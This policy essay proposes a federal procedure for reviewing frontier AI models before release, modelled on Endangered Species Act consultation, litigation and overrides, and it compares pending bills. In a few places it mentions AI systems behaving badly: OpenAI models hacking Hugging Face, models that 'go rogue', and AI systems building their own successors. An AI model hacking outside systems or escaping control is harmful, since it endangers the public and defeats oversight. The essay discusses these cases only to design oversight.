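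If approval gave developers legal protection, they would press the reviewer harder to grant it. A bad approval would also do more damage. If testers passed a model after two days, people harmed by the model might have nobody to sue, and the developer would have less reason to look for dangers the testers had missed.

Congress could reduce these risks by copying the limits on a take statement. An AI statement could cover one version of a model for a fixed period and lapse after a stated number of serious incidents. It should not protect a developer that hid test results.

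A take statement also protects the builder only from penalties under the Endangered Species Act, so a farmer whose land the dam floods can still sue. An AI statement could likewise protect developers from government fines without limiting victims' claims. Developers would want more protection than that, and some might refuse a voluntary review without it. If Congress had to offer more, capping damages and requiring insurance would be better than abolishing the claims.

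### When security is on both sides

Copying section 7(j) for AI would be a mistake. In the Gulf, NMFS judged the danger to the whale and Hegseth judged the military need for oil, so he could accept everything NMFS had found and still demand an exemption. AI testers would themselves be looking for threats to national security. Suppose they found that a model could help attackers shut down a power grid. A defense secretary who said that security required its release would be either disputing the testers' result or claiming that the benefits were greater, and no one could tell which if the secretary's finding were only one sentence long.

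Some good reasons for such a claim would not require releasing the model to the whole public. If the armed forces want the model, the government could give them access. If companies need it to find flaws before an enemy does, the government could give it to trusted partners. Officials could also cite competition with China, but they could make that argument for every model, so they should have to show why it applies to this one.

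Section 7(j) can only let a project go ahead, but officials can also invoke security to stop a release, as they did in June. They could block a model that the testers had cleared, so an override should have to meet the same standard of evidence whether it allows a release or blocks one.

It also matters who signs the override. The defense secretary has no authority over the National Marine Fisheries Service, but does oversee the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models are covered. The secretary could therefore supervise the assessment of a model and overrule the result, while also wanting to use the model. The president would be a better choice because the president also answers for the economy and for hospitals and power companies.

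Like an emergency exception, the override should cover a single model and expire, perhaps after 90 days unless the president renews it. The president should have to set out what the testers found and explain why a narrower release would not be enough. The intelligence committees in Congress should see the full reasons, and the public should at least learn that an override happened. Any conditions that don't defeat the override's purpose should stay in force. The override should not cover publishing a model's weights, because they can't be recalled when it expires.

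The committee's ordinary procedure is a better model than section 7(j) because the committee must compare alternatives and order measures to limit the damage. The procedure can take up to 190 days, which is far too slow for AI, but most of that time is for the hearing and report. If the testers compared the possible conditions during their review, the president could have that comparison the day they finished.

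## What do lawsuits over inadequate review add, and what do they cost?

An agency and its reviewer can both accept a bad review, since the agency wants to go ahead and the reviewer may want to avoid a fight. Under the Endangered Species Act, an outsider can sue them. Lawsuits over the Columbia River dams and pesticides forced agencies to protect fish they had neglected for years, but the litigation has lasted for decades. Outsiders have almost no way to challenge the government's review of an AI model.

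### Who can sue, and for what?

Suppose the Corps permits the steelhead dam without consulting NMFS. The Act lets "any person" sue an agency, company or individual that violates it. The plaintiff must first send written notice and wait 60 days, which gives the Corps a chance to consult and avoid the case. A court can also order the government to pay a successful plaintiff's lawyers, and few people could afford to sue without that provision.

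If NMFS did review the dam but wrote a bad opinion, the plaintiff sues NMFS under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. *Bennett v. Spear* allowed people who lose money because of an opinion to sue this way too. An angler who thinks NMFS was too lenient and a water district that thinks it was too strict can therefore both challenge the same opinion.

Despite the words "any person", a plaintiff needs standing, meaning a personal stake in the case. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservationists sued to make federal agencies consult about projects the agencies funded abroad. Two of them had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where such projects might harm crocodiles, elephants and leopards, and said they hoped to return some day. The Supreme Court held that this did not give them standing. A plaintiff must show that they have suffered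 or will imminently suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a court could remedy it.

The Court relaxed the test slightly for people with a right to a proper procedure. In its example, someone who lives next to the site of a federally licensed dam can sue over a missing environmental study without proving that the study would have stopped the dam. Tribes and fishermen can often show a stake too. *Yurok Tribe Wins Klamath River Ruling* (Ontong, 2026) describes a recent appeals court victory for a tribe and two fishing groups over a federal irrigation project that affects salmon.

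Judges then usually ask whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", not whether they would have decided the same way. They check whether the agency considered the relevant evidence, dealt with the important problems and gave an explanation that fits the facts, and they normally look only at the documents the agency had at the time. Whether the agency wins can therefore depend more on how well it explained its decision than on whether the decision was correct.

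A judge who finds a violation can send the opinion back to the agency for more work, annul it, or issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Judges often leave an opinion in force while the agency reworks it, so sending it back may change nothing on the river for years. Injunctions work faster. Law360's *Judge Bars Oregon Steelhead Stocking In North Santiam River* reports that in September 2026 a judge stopped Oregon from releasing non-native summer steelhead into a river until NMFS updated a flawed opinion on the danger to native winter steelhead. An injunction can also be narrow. Law360's *Mont. Judge Halts DOI River Diversions Over Bull Trout Harm* reports an order that month against diverting water from a Montana river, but only when its flow falls below a set rate.

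### Thirty years on the Columbia River

The federal government runs dams on the Columbia River and its main tributary, the Snake. The dams generate electricity and let barges travel far inland, but they kill young salmon and steelhead on their way to the sea. The basin has 13 protected populations of these fish. Between 1994 and 2016, judges in Oregon rejected five of NMFS's opinions on the dams.

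| Opinion | NMFS's conclusion | Main grounds for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | No jeopardy | NMFS used drought years as its baseline without a good explanation, and brushed aside state and tribal biologists |
| 2000 | An alternative would avoid jeopardy | The alternative relied on habitat and hatchery work that was not reasonably certain to happen |
| 2004 | No jeopardy | NMFS treated much of the harm from the dams as background |
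| 2008, with a 2010 supplement | An alternative would avoid jeopardy | The agencies had not identified specific habitat projects for the years after 2013 |
| 2014 | An alternative would avoid jeopardy | A very small population could pass if it was growing slightly, and NMFS had not dealt properly with climate change |

The 2004 opinion shows why outside review can matter. NMFS reasoned that the agencies had no choice about the dams' existence or some of their operations, so it measured only the extra harm from the choices they did have. The appeals court pointed out that this method could allow a species to die out as long as each step was small. NMFS and the dam operators had both accepted the method, so without a lawsuit it would probably have stood.

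The dams kept operating despite the rejected opinions. The main change came from court orders for more "spill", water sent over a dam instead of through its turbines so that more young fish avoid the turbines. In 2005 Judge James Redden ordered more summer spill at five dams, and in 2017 his successor on the case, Judge Michael Simon, ordered more spring spill starting in 2018. The agencies also modified the dams, for instance by building passages near the surface, where young salmon prefer to swim.

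In 2023 the Biden administration made an agreement that paused the litigation and promised $1 billion for salmon restoration and tribal energy projects, according to PNW Ag Network. The Trump administration cancelled the deal in 2025, and the plaintiffs went back to court. On 25 February 2026 Judge Simon ordered more spill at eight dams. The order largely restored the measures in the cancelled deal, as Schick (2026) reported in *Judge orders protective measures for Columbia River salmon*.

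The 2026 order is unusually clear evidence that a lawsuit changed an action, because the agencies had written down what they would otherwise do. Their draft plan for the year would have reduced spill and raised the reservoirs, according to Columbia Basin Bulletin. Simon required more spill and kept the reservoirs at the previous year's levels, which helps young fish move through the slow water faster. But he refused the plaintiffs' request for emergency measures such as removing salmon predators, The Spokesman-Review reported.

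Barge operators and farmers objected to the order. The Inland Ports and Navigation Group told KSAT (2026) that it would put infrastructure, public safety and the protected fish at risk without proven benefit. Too much spill can hurt fish by raising the level of dissolved gas in the water, and the two main scientific models of the river have given different estimates of how much extra spill helps. Simon rejected the claim that his order would impede power generation, according to RTO Insider's *Judge Orders Spill at Northwest Dams to Aid Salmon, Despite Energy Concerns* (2026).

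None of the 13 populations has recovered enough to leave the protected list. Lawsuits made the dams less deadly than they would have been under the agencies' plans, but could not make the agencies write a plan that worked. Simon complained of years of "avoidance and manipulation" by the government. A judge can order water released over a dam for one season but is poorly equipped to design a recovery programme for a river basin.

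### Consultations that nobody had held

The EPA had mostly skipped consultation on pesticides. In 2001 the Washington Toxics Coalition and other groups sued because the agency had not consulted NMFS about the effects of 54 pesticides on 26 populations of salmon and steelhead. The EPA argued that it had followed the pesticide statute, but in 2002 the court ruled that the agency also had to obey the Endangered Species Act and ordered it to work through all 54 by the end of 2004.

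To protect the fish in the meantime, the court also temporarily banned many uses of these pesticides near salmon streams in January 2004. The ban applied within 20 yards of the streams for ground spraying and within 100 yards for aerial spraying. An appeals court upheld the order in *Washington Toxics Coalition v. EPA* (2005).

The EPA's requests then piled up at NMFS. After another suit, over the delay, NMFS agreed in a 2008 settlement to finish 37 consultations within four years. In the first opinion, that November, it concluded that three common insecticides (chlorpyrifos, diazinon and malathion) would jeopardize 27 of 28 protected salmon and steelhead populations. Farmers had used all three for decades before the EPA requested consultation on their effects on salmon.

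The opinion did little for the fish at first. The court's no-spray zones ended for each pesticide when NMFS completed its review, and the EPA did not put the opinion's recommendations into effect. Another lawsuit led to a 2014 settlement that restored no-spray zones for five pesticides. The manufacturers had also sued, and in *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2013), an appeals court annulled the opinion because NMFS had not adequately explained several assumptions, including that fish would be exposed to lethal concentrations for 96 hours straight. NMFS issued a replacement in 2017 and revised it in 2022, more than 20 years after the first suit.

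Environmental groups brought a much larger case in 2011, covering hundreds of pesticides, and settled most of it in 2023. The EPA agreed to adopt protections covering whole groups of pesticides and species before it finished each individual consultation. This was probably the litigation's most useful result, because the agency could never have caught up one chemical at a time.

### Are the lawsuits worth the trouble?

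The pesticide suits took a great deal of time and money, and the courts caused part of the delay. But the EPA had hardly begun to consult before anyone sued, so the litigation does not explain the whole 20-year delay. In the dam cases, judges repeatedly left a defective opinion in force while NMFS wrote a new one. The usual effect was uncertainty for power companies and irrigators, since their operating rules could change with each ruling.

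Lawsuits also encourage defensive paperwork. A biologist who expects a hostile lawyer to read an opinion will cover every objection, including ones that don't affect the result. This takes time from the next project and makes the important findings harder to see. But some of the extra writing is useful. One Florida office answered requests with a sticker, which it could not have done if it had to explain itself in court.

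The third drawback is that plaintiffs decide what an agency works on. In 2022 the EPA admitted that it had met its duty to protect endangered species in less than 5% of its pesticide decisions. Finishing the work for every pesticide then in litigation would have taken until the 2040s and still covered only about 5% of the EPA's obligations. Lawyers choose cases they can win, and a popular fish attracts more lawyers than an obscure mussel. Without lawsuits, the EPA might have set better priorities, but its record before 2001 suggests that it would have done very little of this work.

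So lawsuits work well for forcing an agency to begin a review it has skipped and for exposing an unreasonable method, but much less well for producing a good review quickly. Several generations of AI models could become obsolete during a case as long as either of these.

### Two changes in how judges treat agencies

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) made it harder to win a suit over an incomplete environmental study. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah. The federal board that approved the railway had published a 3,600-page study, which a lower court rejected because the board had not adequately analyzed the extra drilling and refining that might follow. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, told judges to give agencies substantial deference about how much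 to study and complained that litigation had made such documents longer and projects slower.

He added that a court need not annul a project's approval because of a flaw in a study unless the agency might have refused approval had it done the study properly. This seems fair to a builder when the agency left out a trivial detail, but it is less fair when the missing study is the only thing that could have shown the project was dangerous.

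The ruling concerned NEPA, which doesn't require an agency to choose a safer plan, so the ruling doesn't weaken the section 7 duty to avoid jeopardy. But judges may take the same approach when they decide whether NMFS studied enough. They would almost certainly take it with an AI law that only required officials to test a model and write a report.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), by contrast, the Supreme Court ended courts' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they still defer to agencies on facts. The Services can therefore no longer count on a court to accept a new definition because it is reasonable. This could help either side, depending on who is in office.

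An agency reviewing AI models would have the same problem if Congress told it to hold back "dangerous" models without defining the word. A judge might choose a different definition from the testers'. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and Congress probably should do so for a technology that changes this fast.

### Almost nobody can challenge an AI review

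Section 5(c) of Executive Order 14409 states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Presidents put this sentence in most of their orders. A hospital therefore can't sue under the order if officials test a model badly, and neither can a developer if officials take longer than 30 days. The sentence doesn't remove rights under a statute or the Constitution.

A challenge to the order as a whole would probably fail too. *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026) describes an August ruling that states had no standing to challenge parts of a presidential directive that bound nobody "outside the executive branch". Order 14409 likewise instructs officials and leaves developers free not to participate. A developer would have to wait to sue until officials took action that affected it.

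Even then, a developer might not be able to bring the usual kind of suit. The export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. A developer that received a letter like Anthropic's could still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but not that the decision was merely unreasonable. Just Security noted that the government also never published the order or its legal basis, and Anthropic had only 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

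Members of the public have an even harder time because of standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could only guess that the government would intercept their calls. A hospital that feared a newly released model would have to guess that a criminal would use it to attack that particular hospital. Its best evidence would be a test in which the model broke into software the hospital runs, but the results would be secret.

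### The suit for the framework's records

The Freedom of Information Act avoids the problem of standing, because anyone can ask for federal records and sue if the government doesn't provide them. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, asked for the White House's AI review framework on 7 August 2026 and sued on 1 September. The defendants are two White House offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

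Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It argued that secrecy prevents legal challenges, because courts "cannot review action they cannot identify". It also asked for a quick decision, since each new model could pass through the secret process before an ordinary lawsuit finished.

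In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list of records that the government had to provide. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cited as the record about its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release.

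This list suggests that officials were approving individual recipients for months, so the review affected at least who got access first. It doesn't show whether test results affected those approvals.

The government has a stronger case for withholding the lists of partners than for withholding the framework. The lists came from companies' confidential customer lists, and if they were published, attackers could use them to learn where to find a powerful model. The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information, although a White House official had acknowledged in August that it was not classified. Officials may have classified all or part of it later. By early November, no court was known to have ruled on the government's reasons. If a judge orders the release of all seven pages, the public will learn the rules but not whether officials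 apply them well.

### How much do judges defer on security?

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups sued over the Navy's use of sonar near whales during training off California. A lower court had imposed six conditions, and the Navy challenged two, including a rule to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court removed both. It held that plaintiffs seeking an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. It also gave great weight to senior officers' judgment that the two conditions would hurt training.

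*Winter* would make it very hard to stop the release of an AI model. The plaintiff would have to show before release that serious harm was likely, probably without seeing the tests, and officials might say that the country needed the model for its defence. But the Navy did keep the four conditions it had not challenged, so the suit had already changed the Navy's sonar training before the case reached the Supreme Court.

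Courts are also cautious when developers challenge a security decision. On 8 April 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from military supply chains while the company's lawsuit continued. The United States was at war with Iran at the time. In weighing the harms, the court described Anthropic's side as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

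The same court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one against the company on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into its model, Claude, had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Judge Henderson disagreed about whether the company met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

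The court deferred, but it did examine the evidence. The procurement statute requires a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The government must give the company notice and a chance to respond, though in an emergency it can do so afterwards, and the company has 60 days to petition the appeals court. The June export letter came with none of these protections. A developer facing a government hold would be much better off under the procurement statute, even though Anthropic lost.

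A month earlier, Anthropic had won a parallel case in California over a designation under a different statute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) agreed that the government is "certainly owed deference on weighty issues of national security", but found that officials' own words and actions showed they were punishing the company for its criticism. The two rulings are not strictly inconsistent, because the statutes differ, but they show how much can depend on which law officials choose. An essay in Just Security sensibly argues that courts should defer to security expertise but not to a security claim that hides another motive. Courts can make that distinction only if they can see the evidence of motive, and officials who know this may write less down.

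Judges are more comfortable ruling on deadlines, which they can do without technical expertise. In August 2026 a federal judge in Oregon halted the Defense Department's freeze on wind projects because the department had probably missed the deadlines for reviewing the projects' effect on military readiness, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful*.

Congress can also block these lawsuits. A procurement law quoted in Lawfare bars federal courts from reviewing certain actions when the government has limited what it discloses about them. A similar clause in an AI law would let officials avoid court review by disclosing less.

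### What could replace an open lawsuit?

A developer will fight a decision to hold back a harmless model but has no reason to complain when testers approve a dangerous one. The people a dangerous model might harm have the opposite incentives. Each substitute for open litigation helps one of these groups more than the other.

| Substitute | Whom it mainly protects | Which mistakes it can correct | Main weakness |
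|---|---|---|---|
| Closed hearing with security-cleared lawyers | Developers, and the public if it has its own lawyer | Wrongful holds, and wrongful approvals if someone argues against approval | Lawyers may be unable to discuss the evidence with their clients |
| Specialist court | Depends on who may appear | Either kind | Judges who hear only one side can miss errors |
| Inspector general | Mainly the public | Either kind, usually afterwards | Can't order a change, and the president can dismiss the inspector |
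| Published summaries | The public and smaller developers | Neither directly, but others can act on them | Officials choose what to leave out |
| Developer appeals | Developers | Wrongful holds | Reviewers may approve too much to avoid appeals |

The United States already has a secret specialist court, which approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. As with jeopardy findings, the number of refusals gives a poor idea of the court's influence. It refused only 11 of about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. But unlike the Services, the court had counted the changes it prompted. Its presiding judge told the Senate in 2013 that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in about 24% of applications over three months.

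The court still missed serious mistakes. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The judges had heard only from the government, while the inspector general could read the underlying files and interview the people who wrote the applications. An inspector general would be similarly useful for AI, because investigators with clearances could compare testers' first drafts with the final findings. Inspectors general are vulnerable to dismissal, though. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in a single night in January 2025.

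Closed hearings would suit developers fairly well. A developer already knows its own model, so its cleared lawyer would mainly need to see the classified tests and the intelligence about attackers. The public would also need a lawyer, to argue that the testers had been too lenient. A reasonable precedent is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which since 2015 has been able to appoint outsiders to argue against the government in important cases.

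Published summaries cost less than going to court and would help people who will never have a security clearance. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) about limits on access to AI models, senators asked the administration for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The same format would work for test results. Officials have been moving away from publication, and another U.S. Senate letter (2026) responded to reports that they had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) to stop publishing its findings.

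Developer appeals are the easiest to add but the most dangerous to add alone. If reviewers have to defend every hold in court but never an approval, they have an incentive to approve doubtful models. The Services have less of this problem because conservationists and industry can both sue them, as they did over drilling in the Gulf.

Members of the public could still sue in open court over whether the required procedure was followed. A judge can decide whether a review took place, whether the testers got the access the law promised and whether the reviewer published a summary on time, without hearing evidence about how a model could help someone attack a power station. In the first pesticide suit, for example, the court could rule on whether the EPA had carried out the required consultation without deciding whether diazinon killed salmon.

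## What would a complete review procedure look like, and how close are the bills before Congress?

In November and December 2026, members of Congress published three bills that would let the federal government block the release of a dangerous AI model. According to Targeted News Service, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later. Representative Lori Trahan had already outlined a revision of the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican.

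*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Internal use or release of a frontier model | Release of an advanced model | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations (July text) |
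| Reviewer | Government testers inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Timing | Before internal use and before release | Before release | Audits, without approval of each release (July text) |
| Burden | Developer must meet federal safety standards | Developer must obtain approval | Commerce secretary must justify an emergency order (July text) |
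| Power to block or set conditions | Secretary can block a release, and CAISSI can limit the pace of development | No release without a licence | Government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |
| Court review | Ordinary suits against agencies, unless Congress provides otherwise | Ordinary suits against agencies, unless Congress provides otherwise | Federal courts in Washington (July text) |
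| Start date | Emergency orders almost at once, most other rules after 18 months | Depends on having verifiers in place | Depends on having auditors in place |

The entries on court review for SAFE and MONITOR are inferences from the general law on federal agencies, and the start dates for MONITOR and FRONTIER are inferences from their reliance on outside organisations.

### What each bill gets right

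Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three, and it does have the best reviewer. Government testers would work inside the companies and examine a model before its developer used it internally, when changing it is still fairly easy. CAISSI could also require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to keep within limits on how fast their models improve. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would give them a reason to want a legal shield like the one an incidental take statement gives builders. In November, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office also promised civil penalties in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

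SAFE's biggest weakness is the 18-month wait. If METR's trend continued, the best models could complete tasks about 30 times as long by the end of it. Some delay is hard to avoid. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made this point about an OpenAI proposal that calls for severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, which rely on methods that do not yet exist. But developers need no new methods to tell the government about a planned model and give testers access to it. Congress could make those duties take effect immediately and the safety standards later.

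The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release, which would supply the federal decision that AI releases now lack. If the regulator did nothing, the model would stay unreleased. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, also describes the White House framework as de facto licensing, but under rules the public hasn't seen, whereas a statute would be public. The bill's weak point is the verification organisations, which will have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them.

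FRONTIER would require the least of developers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes the July version, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual computer calculations) and put heavier duties on developers that spend more. It also included protections that Anthropic did not have in June: the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order only with a written finding, had the burden of justifying the order, and might have to defend it in court.

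The July bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out large harms that build up over many smaller incidents. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), a single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A model that helped criminals carry out a hundred attacks costing $50 million each would do $5 billion of damage without meeting that test. The Services have made the same mistake with sea turtles by approving many small harms without adding them up.

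Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July bill left the decision to release a seriously threatening model with its developer, and that a market for private audits would take years to develop. The bill would have overridden some state laws immediately, so there could have been a long period with neither those laws nor private audits. The November revision addresses some of these concerns. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it lets states go further and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that build their own successors.

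Capacity is another worry. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July text gave nearly all the work to a new under secretary and did not mention CAISI. The essay expects little from CAISI in the near future but doubts that a new office would do better.

A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act of 18 September, would also impose mandatory requirements, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Hashim and colleagues leave it out of their list of serious frontier AI bills.

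### An emergency stop is not a review

Several other proposals focus on stopping a model that has already proved dangerous. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft would do something similar, give AI companies a duty of care and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

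An emergency power is worth having and may be the easiest part to pass. But officials need to know which models to stop, and without routine testing they may find out only after an attack.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the original FRONTIER Act as pending in committee since 23 July. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced. Democrats will control the next Congress, but SAFE has only one Republican sponsor, and President Trump could veto whatever passes. California may act sooner. A report commissioned by its governor recommends giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns, and the governor-elect has promised to start work on the recommendations in January.

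The European Union already has many of these powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their sale and fine their developers, although developers don't need its approval before a release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

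### Early notice and a short first review

A complete procedure can take most of its structure from section 7. The day counts that follow are illustrative and come from no bill.

The procedure would begin before training, when a developer would notify CAISSI of a planned large training run, describe its security and file a first release plan. The Services already offer builders early consultation, but builders can decline it. Notice to CAISSI would be compulsory, because a developer that sees no danger won't volunteer for a review. This is an inference from the 22 cases in which an agency missed a danger that NMFS found.

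The bills disagree about what should trigger a duty. FRONTIER uses a count of operations, while a July bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at seriously risky tasks. Warner's definition identifies dangerous models better, since a small model can be better at hacking than a huge one. It also covers abilities that a filter hides. Before training, though, a developer can count operations but can't measure abilities. The count could therefore trigger the notice, and measured abilities could trigger the review. A developer whose model fell below the operations threshold would still have to notify CAISSI if the finished model beat a published hacking test.

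Once the model was trained, CAISSI would have 14 days for a first review, during which the developer could use the model only for testing. If CAISSI agreed in writing that serious danger was unlikely, the review would end there. This first review would work like informal consultation under the Endangered Species Act, with a deadline. The number of models cleared at this stage would depend on where officials set the threshold.

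Developers also release too many minor versions for anyone to review each one from scratch. The Services handle a similar problem with programmatic consultation, in which one review covers many similar actions. For example, NMFS might review all the Corps's permits for small docks on one stretch of coast, set common conditions, and then check only that each new dock meets them.

CAISSI could approve a family of models in the same way. A new version would need only a short notice if it scored close to the reviewed model on the same tests, kept the same safeguards and stayed on the developer's servers. Two precautions seem necessary:

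- CAISSI should test a random sample of these versions itself, because the Forest Service's assessments were poor when its staff cleared their own projects.
- The developer should compare each version with the one CAISSI reviewed, not with the previous version. Otherwise twenty small improvements could add up to a large one that nobody examined, which is how the 2004 opinion on the Columbia River dams could have let a species die out.

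#### Would this favour the largest companies?

Mandatory review would probably favor large companies a little. A company with thousands of staff can keep a team just to file notices and spread the cost over many models. FRONTIER addresses this by giving lighter duties to developers that spend less. That works for paperwork but less well for testing, because criminals can misuse a dangerous model regardless of how much its developer spent.

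Lowering the cost of review is safer than exempting developers from it. CAISI could run the first review free of charge and publish its forms and time limits. Publishing them would improve on a framework that only selected companies have seen. A small company that adapts someone else's reviewed model could rely on the earlier review and submit only its changes. Approvals that cover a whole family of models would still help large developers most, since they release the most versions.

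### The full review

A model that didn't pass the first review would go to a full review of up to 45 days. CAISSI could extend it once, by 30 days, if it explained in writing what it still needed to know, a requirement taken from the consultation rules. The 45-day limit is a compromise between the order's 30 days and the Services' 135, and it would be too short without the early notice.

The review period would start when CAISI had a complete file and full access, and would pause if the developer withdrew either. Until the review ended, the developer could not publish the weights, sell access or promise customers a launch date. This restriction adapts section 7(d)'s ban on irreversible commitments.

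Section 7 is less helpful on missed deadlines. If developers can release a model once the deadline passes, they gain by overwhelming the testers. The Institute for Security and Technology saw this weakness in OpenAI's proposal, under which the review lapses at its deadline and so constrains a developer only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to finish it. But if the hold continues past the deadline, officials can block a model by not finishing the review.

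If CAISSI misses its deadline, the better rule depends on whether anyone can reverse the release. A model that stays on its developer's servers could go to trusted partners when the deadline passed, and to everyone 30 days later. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights would have to wait until CAISSI finished, but could ask a judge to order a decision within a week.

#### Could the review itself cause a leak?

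Each tester given access to a dangerous model adds to the risk that someone steals or mishandles it. CAISSI should not keep copies of the weights, because a government store of every company's strongest models would be a major target for spies. Its staff could do most of their work on the developer's servers, which would fit SAFE's plan to put testers inside the companies. Classified tests are harder to run there because the developer shouldn't see them. They might need a sealed set of machines that both sides control.

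News of a decision could also leak. Anthropic became a public company in November with a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so a trader who learned early of a hold on its next model could make a lot of money. Testers and officials who know about a pending decision should face the same trading bans as company insiders.

#### What about foreign models?

The full review would end in a written finding, as formal consultation does. It would describe what the model can do, how likely the danger is, and which tests CAISSI had no time to run. It should also compare the model with what attackers can already get, including models from foreign competitors.

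US law can reach a foreign company that sells access to Americans, and the July FRONTIER text covers developers in "interstate or foreign commerce". But US officials cannot recall weights published abroad. If a free foreign model can already do everything the reviewed model can, holding the American one costs its developer money and protects nobody. Until such a model appears, a hold can help, mainly if defenders use the time to fix their software.

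So foreign competition is a good reason to keep holds short and to require this comparison in every finding. It is a weaker reason to have no review, because even a two- or three-month lead gives enough time to repair a lot of software.

### Blocking, overriding and reopening

If CAISSI found a serious danger, it would first look for conditions that met the four tests for a reasonable and prudent alternative. It could refuse the release only if no conditions met those tests. For less serious dangers, it could require only minor measures.

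A government that can block models can use that power to punish their developers, and some people suspected this in June. The July version of FRONTIER guards against this well by requiring a written finding, placing the burden on the secretary and allowing a challenge in court. Two protections that are not in the bills also seem worth adding. An emergency order could expire after 14 days unless CAISSI's technical staff supported it in writing. CAISSI could also publish how many models it had held from each developer and for how long, so that a pattern of hostility would be visible.

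Too many protections would make the power useless. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Washington would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that other safety advocates were also angry about the draft and that the company said it would revise it. One way to satisfy both sides is to require more evidence for longer holds. Officials could stop a release for two weeks on a credible warning, but would need a full finding to stop it for three months.

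The last parts of the procedure mostly resemble section 7. The president could override CAISSI in either direction, for one model and for 90 days, after publishing unclassified reasons. This adapts the Endangered Species Committee's ordinary procedure, with a time limit inferred from the Gulf exemption. New evidence could reopen a finished review on the same four grounds that reopen a consultation. The developer or a security-cleared lawyer for the public could appeal to a judge, who would have 14 days to rule.

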